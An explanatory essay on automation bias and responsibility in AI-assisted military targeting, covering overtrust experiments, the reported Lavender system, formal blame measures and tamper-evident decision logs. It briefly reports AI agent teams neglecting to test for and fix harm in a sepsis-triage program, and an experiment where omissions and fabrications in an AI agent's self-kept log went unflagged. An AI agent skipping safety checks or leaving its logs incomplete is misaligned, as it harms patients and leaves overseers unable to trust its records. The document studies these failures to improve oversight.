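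*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results, from two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking four as enemies and four as civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been an enemy or a civilian, heard a robot's opinion, could change their answer, and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Participants did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed with them at random.

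When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. They reversed their first judgement about whether to kill in 62 and 67 per cent of cases, respectively. After the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online, where it was worse than chance.

The robot's form and manner made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and participants still changed 65 per cent of their answers when a plain machine displayed its assessment in a text box. They were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, and those taking part online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Participants were somewhat more reluctant to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

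Horowitz and Kahn tested a less extreme task on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers said the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as extensively tested in some cases and still being tested in others. Participants who got advice changed their answers 23 per cent of the time.

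Survey participants' willingness to follow the AI varied with how much they knew about AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. If they are right, a short introduction to an AI tool could make officers rely on it too much. But the survey compared different people and did not test the effect of training. It also does not directly show how often relying on the AI led to error, because a changed answer might be a correction.

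Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could still check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These are percentages of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

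This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were much better at the task in practice. They identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this difference, but the cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

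The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure probably overstates aversion to AI, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds. About 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, which would make about 519 of the easier ones, and the analysis covers 516. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine.

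Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, since a tested system deserves more confidence. But in the experiment the label was unrelated to accuracy, and the cadets had no way to find this out. A reviewer in a real headquarters may also have to trust such a label without being able to check it, so her competence depends partly on whether the testers did their work honestly and under realistic conditions.

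These results differ greatly from those of Holbrook and colleagues, and access to independent information may explain much of the difference. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could still see the evidence. In the drone simulation, the symbol had disappeared, so they had only an uncertain memory to compare with the robot's assessment. The two studies differ in other ways too, so comparing them doesn't test this explanation, but it suggests that giving a reviewer something she can check may do more than telling her to be sceptical.

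In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. They then faced an imaginary dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, 49 per cent of those with a robot and 48 per cent of those with a human changed their answer. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed did so again. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds simply because they were asked twice. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so the study can show that advisers influenced the cadets but not that they led them into error. Still, the similarity between the groups suggests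 that people may defer to an adviser of any kind, and that replacing the software with a confident colleague would not necessarily produce a better review.

None of these simulations can show how often a real targeting officer approves a mistake. Participants worked on simplified tasks, sometimes with only seconds to decide. An officer has colleagues, lawyers and a target folder, but she also has a superior waiting for the list and may be twelve hours into her work. These differences could push the error rate in either direction. The advice in the experiments was also wrong far more often than any software an armed force would knowingly buy, so the results may overstate how well real reviewers catch mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer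 who has seen the software be right 500 times in a row has little reason to expect the next recommendation to be wrong.

### Feeling responsible, acting carefully and being responsible

A reviewer may feel less responsible for a strike, and may check it less carefully, because a machine recommended it. Neither implies that she is less responsible. Evidence that reviewers feel less responsible should be kept separate from evidence that they check less carefully.

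Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. In some scenarios an attack was clearly justified, in some it was clearly wrong, and in others it would kill enemies but endanger civilians, while holding back might endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without a recommendation from an AI. After seeing the outcome, they rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

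The average rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it, and 73.3 when participants had 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 when they had 4. These drops are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. Their decisions seem to have depended on the scenario. They attacked in 96 per cent of the clear cases for attack, 2 per cent of the clear cases against and 60 per cent of the hard ones, and Salatino and colleagues report no effect of AI or time pressure on these rates. But a study of 36 people could easily miss a small effect, and an officer can attack just as often while thinking about it less. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure may have relied too much on the AI, but they do not report how often anyone followed its advice.

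The classic experiment on shared responsibility measured whether people acted. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put New York students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. Each student then heard a recording of what seemed to be another student having a seizure and begging for help. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went for help before the voice cut off, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were. The average response time rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166.

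Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students in the larger groups said that the others' presence had not affected what they did, but the results show that it had. So if an officer sincerely says that he checked a target as carefully as he would have alone, that is weak evidence that he did.

For a system with several reviewers, the victim's chance of getting help from anyone is more relevant than each bystander's chance of helping. Darley and Latané calculate the probability that at least one of *n* bystanders helps as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is each bystander's chance of helping. With five bystanders at 31 per cent each, the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure is 84 per cent, almost the same as the 85 per cent with a single bystander. Early on, the four extra people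 made help less likely. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander would have helped about half the time, and a group of five not at all. An armed force that requires four more approvals for a target may likewise get no more checking than before. This is only an analogy, since the students, unlike reviewers, had no assigned duty and could not talk to each other.

Similar behaviour occurs in teams that contain no people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, comparing a single AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, one as manager and eight as programmers. Each had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the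 test data. With three of the models, the teams' programs caught between 35 and 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. With the other two, the gaps were about 1 and 5 points.

The teams ran the complete program on real data less often than the single agent, discovered harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted repair, the difference fell to 4 points, so these behaviours statistically account for 84 per cent of the gap. The agents mostly kept to the module the manager had assigned them. This resembles a strike in which nobody checks whether the building is a clinic because the lawyer checks only the law and the weaponeer checks only the blast radius.

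Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Making one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and able to change any part of it, worked better. This raised the score by 26 points over the ordinary team, and by 32 when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements at the start. The lead could see the whole program and fix problems in it, while many of the reviewers could only send a colleague's work back.

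This finding warrants some caution. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour with access to each run's outcome, which may have affected its classifications even though it had to quote evidence. An AI agent's neglect of a task outside its instructions is also weak evidence of why a tired officer would neglect one. The finding applies more directly where an armed force uses several AI agents to check its intelligence.

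None of this settles who is responsible, because Thompson's conditions for blame do not include how responsible a person felt. An officer who felt that the decision belonged to the software had the same power to refuse as one who felt responsible for it. If that feeling led her to skip a check, that is a further fault. But if she had five seconds and no image, she may deserve less blame because she had little control, however responsible she felt. The people who set the pace and designed the screen then bear more responsibility, particularly if they knew how reviewers tend to behave in those conditions.

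### Lavender and the dispute over 20 seconds

The best-known account of hurried review in a real war concerns Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army reportedly used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call in April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the excerpt in Longreads (2024), the system marked tens of thousands of people, and early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists without having to check why it had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp".

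Fortune (2024) reported that the system was 90 per cent accurate, but could not verify the unnamed sources. If that is right, about 100 of every 1,000 names were wrong, and one officer could approve all 1,000 in five and a half hours. Checking the target's sex would catch few of these errors. Suppose ten of the 100 people wrongly marked were women. The officer would remove those ten and approve 990 names, of which 90, or about 9 per cent, would still be wrong. More time would not have helped much if the officer spent it on the same check, because a male voice or name is not evidence that the target is a militant.

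The Israeli army disputes this account. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools served a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. It says publicly that such systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target meets the legal definition. If analysts did this, they had the independent information that the officers in Abraham's account lacked. But the officers were describing practice, and a rule requiring a check does not show that anyone had time to carry it out.

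Later work casts doubt on part of the original story. Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that reports that reviewers had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the levels of confidence its commanders would accept. The footnote is brief, in a paper on another subject, and does not explain why the officer who said he took 20 seconds would be mistaken. He may have described his own work accurately, even if it was not typical of the army. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the evidence points to a greater concern with speed than with accuracy, but that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the army's systems.

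The two explanations assign the main decision to different people. If reviewers had time and information but trusted Lavender too readily, the problem was automation bias, and better training might have reduced it. If commanders chose how much uncertainty to accept, or told officers that they could adopt the lists without checking them, the officers were following a policy. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, noting that procedures can instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer as careful as the West Point cadets could follow such a procedure exactly and still approve the 90 wrong names.

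## Calculating each participant's share of responsibility

The dispute over Lavender is partly about whether the reviewers or their commanders contributed more to the strikes. Several researchers have tried to calculate such contributions. Their formulas require exact definitions, which makes it easier to see what each formula measures and leaves out.

### How close an act came to being decisive

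An act is usually considered a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when people do more than enough to bring the outcome about. *Responsibility and Blame*, a 2004 paper by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, gives the example of an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No single vote changed the result, so by the usual test no vote was a cause. Chockler and Halpern instead consider whether a vote would decide the result if some of the other votes were changed. If five other voters had switched sides, the candidate would have won 6–5, and the result would have depended on each of the six remaining votes.

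They define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person's act decisive. In the 11–0 election, each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. A person whose act is not a cause scores 0.

Suppose four reviewers all approve a strike on a building that is now a school. If one objection is enough to stop a strike, any of them could have stopped it alone, so each scores 1. If two objections are needed, a reviewer's objection would have made the difference only if one colleague had also objected, so each scores 1/2. The last column of the table shows the opposite case, in which all four object and the school is not hit.

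| Objections it takes to stop a strike | Score of each reviewer if all four approve | Score of each reviewer if all four object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Chockler and Halpern suggest treating low scores as a sign that a system can tolerate failures. If one objection is enough to stop a strike and four people object, each scores 1/4, because the other three could miss the school and the strike would still not happen. This rule, which makes each approver fully responsible if the strike goes ahead, therefore also protects the school best. It would also block the most strikes on lawful targets, but the scores do not reflect this.

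Each participant is scored separately, so the scores can add up to more than 1. If four approvers each hold a veto, each scores 1, and adding a fifth with the same veto would not lower anyone's score. This fits Thompson's view that people cannot excuse themselves by saying a colleague would have done the same. But a person's score can change because of what colleagues do. If it takes two objections to stop a strike and all four reviewers approve it, each scores 1/2. If one of them objects, the other three each score 1, although they acted the same way in both cases.

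Chockler and Halpern's formula matches ordinary judgements of responsibility fairly well, at least in a simple game. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group that had to count triangles. The formula predicted these judgements better than the usual test for causation or a model based on how far each player's count was from the correct number.

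Chockler and Halpern's measure handles other cases less well. It gives a score of 1 to the only voter in an election decided 1–0 and also to each voter on the winning side of a 100–99 vote, though voters in the larger election can reasonably feel that others share the responsibility. Chockler and Halpern raise this example themselves and concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility".

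### Blame and what a person believed

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. To account for knowledge, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given their beliefs before acting. To calculate it, we work out the person's degree of responsibility in each situation they thought possible, then average the results, weighting each result by how likely they thought that situation was.

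They illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which one it is. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if every marksman thinks each of the ten is equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

For example, an approver who can veto a strike might think there is a 5 per cent chance that the building is a school. He scores 1 if it is a school, because his approval is decisive, and 0 if it is not, because no school is destroyed. His degree of blame for destroying a school is therefore 0.05 × 1, or 0.05.

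An analyst is 90 per cent sure that a targeted building is a school. She says nothing, because she thinks an objection would have only a 10 per cent chance of reaching anyone who could stop the strike. Her silence makes a difference only if the building is a school and her objection would have reached such a person, so her degree of blame is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09.

These scores are close, even though the analyst was 18 times as confident as the approver that the building was a school. The calculation in effect multiplies knowledge by power. A workflow that gives knowledge to some people and power to others, like the one that led to the strike on the imaginary clinic, can leave everyone with a low score.

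The analyst's score also depends on how we set up the model. The figure of 0.09 treats the fate of her message as a fixed background fact. If we instead treat it as something that might have been different, her silence scores 1/2 even in the cases where the message would have been lost, because a single change, a working connection, would have made her silence decisive. Those cases have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so her degree of blame rises to 0.09 + 0.81 × 1/2, or 0.495, although nothing about her has changed. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the right choice of variables may not be obvious, and here the choice makes more than a fivefold difference.

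So far, the scores have been based on people's actual beliefs, which rewards those who avoid finding things out. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the drug kills the patient, the doctor's degree of blame is 0 given his actual beliefs. But a lawyer could argue that he should have known about the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high if it is calculated from the beliefs he would then have had.

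The same change can greatly alter the scores for a strike. If the approver should have opened a recent satellite image that would have raised his estimate from 5 to 80 per cent, his degree of blame becomes 0.80. If he was only expected to know how often entries of that age are wrong, it might be 0.10. If the analyst should have known that a phone call to the targeting staff had a 60 per cent chance of stopping the strike, hers becomes 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The formula can't be applied without first deciding what each of them ought to have known, which is usually the main point in dispute.

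A commander's degree of blame also depends on how the outcome is described. If he signs the earlier list of 1,000 targets knowing that each is 99 per cent likely to be right, his degree of blame for a mistaken strike on any particular building is 0.01. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 entries are right is about 1 in 23,000, so his degree of blame for hitting at least one wrong building is above 0.999.

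### How much a person adds to the machine's output

Chockler and Halpern's formula describes a single past event. The engineers Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that designers instead need to know a person's average contribution over many future decisions whose details nobody knows yet. Their model estimates this from how well we could predict the person's actions from the machine's recommendations alone.

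The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an event has several possible results with probabilities *p*, its entropy *H* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for an event with two possible results. An event that happens 2 per cent of the time has an entropy of about 0.14 bits, because a guess that it will not happen is nearly always right. An event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0.

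Call the machine's recommendation *Y* and the person's action *X*. For a system in which the person has the final word, the score is

*H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

The denominator is our uncertainty about what the person will do before we know the machine's recommendation, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. The score is 0 if the person always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if knowing the recommendation does not help us predict the action at all.

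Suppose software recommends striking half of the sites it examines and sparing the other half. An officer overturns 2 per cent of its recommendations at random, including both recommendations to strike and recommendations to spare. She still strikes half of the sites, so the denominator is 1 bit. The numerator is the entropy of an event that happens 2 per cent of the time, so she scores about 0.14. If she overturns 20 per cent, she scores 0.72. An officer who can cancel recommended strikes but cannot add new ones scores about half as much, roughly 0.07 if she cancels 2 per cent of them and 0.37 if she cancels 20 per cent.

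A high score is not evidence of good judgement, since an officer who ignores the software and tosses a coin scores 1. The next table illustrates this, assuming that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, half of them recommendations to strike and half to spare.

| What the officer does | Score | Wrong decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 0 | 20 |
| Overturns exactly the 20 wrong ones | 0.14 | 0 |
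| Overturns 20 at random | 0.14 | about 39 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 1 | about 500 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 980 |

The score measures how much of the variation in the officer's decisions the software's output leaves unexplained. The perfect reviewer therefore gets the same score as the one who overturns recommendations at random. The score does not measure power either. The officer who reverses every recommendation scores 0, because we can predict his decisions exactly from the software's output.

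Douer and Meyer mainly apply the model to ideal operators, who know how good the machine is and make the best possible use of all their information. Their example is a weapon that finds and classifies objects but needs some human involvement before or during an attack. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's score falls below 20 per cent. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human will have much influence.

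The model does not distinguish between a weapon that waits for approval and one that attacks unless someone aborts, because it leaves out time. If the operator is distracted, the first weapon does not attack and the second does, so this is a serious omission for targeting.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed an automated system's classification of the item. The researchers made the task harder for half of the students. Every student worked with two systems, one that classified 69 per cent of items correctly and one that classified 87 per cent correctly.

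| Student's task | System | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the general pattern well, and the students' ratings of their own contribution followed the same pattern. The large exception was students with the hard task and the accurate system, who relied on the system much less than they should have. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and following the light every time. Douer and Meyer attribute this mainly to the students overestimating their own ability. Such underreliance is the opposite of automation bias, and it means that a person can contribute a lot to decisions by making them worse. The students found out after each decision whether they had been right, which target reviewers seldom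 do.

A person's predicted score depends on which errors the machine is set to avoid, as well as on its accuracy. For a person doing the hard task with the accurate system, the score rises from 12 to 73 per cent if the designers set the system to miss almost no defects, so that it also rejects 65 per cent of good items. The score rises because a sensible user then has to rely more on her own judgement. Officers reviewing the output of targeting software that marks almost every building near a base as military could likewise get a higher score, but that would be a poor reason to buy the software.

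### When a group approves what each member opposes

Entropy and decisiveness both assign each person a number. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that for some group decisions it may be right to hold no individual responsible. Suppose three reviewers vote separately on three premises, and a strike goes ahead if a majority accepts each premise.

| | Is the building military? | Would destroying it serve the objectives? | Is the civilian harm acceptable? | Reviewer's own conclusion |
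|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | No | Yes | Yes | Do not strike |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | Do not strike |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | No | Do not strike |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strike |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the group approves the strike. Yet each reviewer rejects one premise and therefore opposes the strike, so they would have unanimously rejected it in a direct vote. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) describes a hiring committee that, in the same way, invites a candidate none of its members wants to invite.

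Pettit concludes that it may be that no member of such a group is responsible for the decision, since each answered the questions honestly and opposed the result. This would be a responsibility void, an outcome that several people's actions produce but none of them is responsible for. Pettit uses such cases to argue for holding the group itself responsible.

Braham and van Hees rejected this conclusion in 2011. Their later paper *Voids or Fragmentation* restates their view that a person is responsible for an outcome if they can act autonomously, their act contributed to the outcome, and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. Reviewer A had such an alternative because A could have voted no on all three premises. Only C would then have supported the second premise, and the reviewers would have rejected the strike. B and C also had such alternatives, so all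 three are responsible. Chockler and Halpern's formula also gives each of them the maximum score of 1.

This reply assumes that people can reasonably vote against their own opinion, which may be true on a hiring committee. The assumption is much harder to accept for a military lawyer who must report whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, because a false answer would mislead everyone who later relied on it. Braham and van Hees accept that a responsibility void appears if a moral rule forbids such voting. In targeting, the better remedy is to let each reviewer object to the strike as a whole. Reviewers who oppose the strike can then stop it without giving a false answer, and those who do not object can no longer blame the voting rule.

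In *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation*, Hindriks (2009) objects instead that Pettit's argument neglects people's flawed assessments of the reasons before them. If the building was a school, B and C were wrong to call it military, and they may deserve blame for how they reached that answer even if they opposed the strike on other grounds.

Duijf and Van De Putte show that some voting rules can produce voids even when members may vote against their own opinions. The rule in the table does not produce them because a yes to any premise counts in favour of the strike, so a reviewer can always make the strike less likely by voting no. Voids can arise when a rule counts the same answer for a decision in some cases and against it in others, since members may then have no vote that is clearly better for preventing the decision.

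Braham and van Hees also describe responsibility voids that come from false but justified beliefs. In earlier work, they considered these voids too peculiar to worry about in committees. They may be less peculiar in targeting, where one outdated database entry can give every reviewer the same false belief.

### Using the numbers

These methods are most useful before anything has gone wrong. A designer can use Chockler and Halpern's formula to see how many reviewers could miss a school before a strike went ahead. Douer and Meyer's method can help her find posts in which a person is formally in charge but adds almost nothing to the software's output. They warn that people in such posts may be blamed when the system fails. Their score needs to be read alongside the number of errors the person corrects and introduces, because making decisions at random could also improve it.

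The order of decisions also matters. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) compares factories that decide simultaneously where to dump a pollutant with factories that decide in turn, and concludes that deciding simultaneously is probably the worst arrangement for enforcing individual responsibility. Suppose it takes two objections to stop a strike and the first of four reviewers objects. If the others vote in turn and can see this, each knows that one more objection would be enough, which they wouldn't know if everyone voted at once. But reviewers who see a row of approvals may check less carefully. An armed force could avoid this by having reviewers record their judgements separately, then showing them all the objections before a final vote.

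Braham and van Hees prove that a decision rule can prevent both voids and what they call fragmentation only if one person can force any outcome. Fragmentation means that people are responsible for different features of the same outcome, as when one officer is responsible for the choice of building and another for the size of the bomb. They consider fragmentation less bad than a void. Giving one commander complete control would avoid both problems in theory, but the proof assumes that people have the relevant knowledge, and a commander with 58 seconds per target would lack it.

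The scores cannot establish guilt. Chockler and Halpern write that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which seem necessary for moral judgement. Two approvers with the same beliefs each score 0.05, even if one hoped to hit a school and the other was trying to protect his own troops. The law also does not always divide responsibility into degrees. They point out that under American tort law, the owner of a $100 bottle that two people broke may be able to recover the full $100 from one of them.

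Douer and Meyer's score is also an average, so it can't be used to judge a single decision. An officer who cancels 2 per cent of recommended strikes scores about 0.07, but she may have approved one strike while a photograph of children in a playground was on her screen. To judge that decision, we would need evidence of what she saw, when she saw it and what she could have done next.

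## What records can show about a decision

Armed forces have to save most of this evidence at the time of the decision, because afterwards analysts correct the database, suppliers replace the software and witnesses forget. People familiar with the strike in Minab gave journalists different accounts of what officials had thought the building was.

### What an inquiry would need

An inquiry needs a copy of the data exactly as the reviewer received them. A link to the database entry is not enough, because someone may have corrected the entry since. The copy should include the age and source of each fact, not just one date for the whole entry.

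The inquiry also needs the version of the program and of any AI model, the settings, the exact prompt (the instructions and data that the model received), and the full recommendation, including the options that the software ranked lower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers of AI agents to log similar information, including plans that the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. When several agents work together, it makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the records coherent across organisations. This would be hard in targeting, where the folder, the images and the target list may belong to different agencies and a company supplies the software.

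People's actions are easier to overlook. Investigators need to know what was on each person's screen, which warnings appeared, who dismissed them, how long each person spent on the target and what reason the approver gave. Without a copy of the screen, they might assume that a reviewer knew everything in the target folder when she had seen only a summary.

The table shows an invented log for the imaginary fuel depot, where one of the three buildings is now a clinic.

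| Time | Entry | Questions it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Software saves a copy of the database entry. The coordinates date from 2024, but the description "fuel store" comes from a 2013 photograph. | What did the database contain, and how old was each fact? |
| 14:02:12 | Software saves the model's version, settings and prompt, which asks for sites that supply the patrol boats. | Which software made the recommendation, and what did staff ask it to do? |
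| 14:02:31 | The model ranks the depot 12th of 90 targets and recommends destroying all three buildings. Its second option is to destroy only the pumps. | What did the software recommend, and what else did it offer? |
| 14:20:05 | The reviewer opens a summary page. She does not open the page with the photograph. | What did she see? |
| 14:20:09 | A warning appears that the image is more than five years old. | Did the system warn her? |
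| 14:20:12 | She dismisses the warning and picks "reviewed" from a menu. | Who dismissed it, how quickly and on what stated ground? |
| 14:20:51 | She forwards the first option to the commander. | How long did she spend, and which option did she choose? |
| 16:45:00 | The commander opens a list of all 90 targets. It has no column for warnings. | What did the commander see? |
| 16:52:30 | He approves the whole list and types "supports objectives". | Who approved the strike, when and for what stated reason? |

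The reviewer spent 46 seconds on the target and dismissed the warning after three. She had a reason to doubt the description and did nothing about it. The commander spent seven and a half minutes on 90 targets, an average of five seconds each, and can truthfully say that he never saw the warning. Investigators would then ask who designed a list without warnings and why the commander thought five seconds was enough. They would also ask why the reviewer passed over the second option, destroying only the pumps, which might have spared the clinic.

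The log does not include the imagery analyst's note, which never left her unit's files, or any memo telling the commander that many entries were years out of date. It also contains no request for vetting, but this proves that nobody made one only if the log would have recorded it.

### Tracing each fact to its source

Provenance records can fill some of these gaps by tracing information from one system to the next. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format for these records, called PROV, in 2013. PROV's intended uses include audit trails, according to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains standards for describing data.

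W3C's *PROV-DM*, the core of the standard, describes three kinds of thing. Entities are items such as a photograph or a database entry. Activities are events that create, use or change entities, such as an analyst's review. Agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible for them. It also records which entities derive from others.

For the depot, the photograph is an entity and an analyst's review of it is an activity. The review produces the database entry, from which the line on the target list and the symbol on Maven's map both derive. A planner can trace all three matching records back to one photograph. If the analyst corrects the coordinates, PROV can represent the corrected version as a new entity derived from the old one, so an inquiry can still find the earlier version.

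In PROV, calling an agent responsible means only that the record links them to an item or event. An inquiry can use that link to decide whom to question, but the link doesn't establish that the person did anything wrong. The record can also be false. An analyst might cite a recent image he never opened, and the chain from image to target list would still look sound.

### Logs that reveal tampering

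After a strike kills civilians, someone may want to change the log. Engineers can make changes detectable with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from text. Changing one letter produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly find another text that produces the same code.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes such a log for AI agents. Each entry has a number, the hash of the previous entry and its own hash, which the program calculates as

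*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, contents of entry *n*)

where *H* is the hash function. Suppose an officer deletes the sixth entry of the depot's log, in which the reviewer dismisses the warning. The numbering now has a gap, and the seventh entry contains a hash that matches nothing before it. If he rewrites the sixth entry instead and recalculates its hash, the seventh still contains the old one. He would have to recalculate every later entry as well.

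Someone with full control of a log can rewrite its entries and recompute the hashes, which are short codes calculated from those entries. Such changes can be detected if the latest hash is deposited somewhere the operator cannot change it. Central Command could, for example, send a hash to an outside inspector every hour. The hash reveals nothing about the targets, but if anyone later rewrites the entries it covers, the new hash will not match the inspector's copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if only the operator keeps the log, others still have to trust the operator. It also notes that a matching hash proves only that a record existed at a certain time and has not changed since. The record itself may still be wrong, for example if two officers share a login and the log names the wrong one.

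Omissions are harder to catch than alterations. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. The log's hash chain flagged none of them, whereas a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The paper also proves that if the operator never logs an action, every hash and signature still matches, so the log looks the same as if the action had never happened.

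*Mandato* (2026), another design for AI agents, seems to contradict this by promising that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting the operator. The two papers are compatible if completeness means only that nobody has removed an entry since the last deposited hash. An inquiry into a strike needs a stronger kind of completeness, because the decisive event may have been a telephone call that the log never recorded. Investigators would have to compare the log with records that other people kept, such as the database server's list of retrievals or the orders that the missile unit received. They would need these independent records to prove that an officer broke no rule, although a single genuine log entry may be enough to prove a violation.

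### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry a recorder like an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and the machine's relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out how and why the machine caused an accident. Winfield started to program one a few years later, according to Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021). A later paper, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, offers a draft standard for recording sensor data, movements and control decisions so that near misses as well as accidents can be investigated.

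Machine recordings can correct people's memories, as the combat system's data did after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. A single recorder suits a drone that picks its own targets. Decision support is harder to record this way because the relevant events happen over days or years, in several offices and on several systems. Recording near misses may be the most useful practice to adopt. If armed forces kept full logs of strikes that a reviewer stopped at the last moment, they could learn which checks work without waiting for a fatal mistake.

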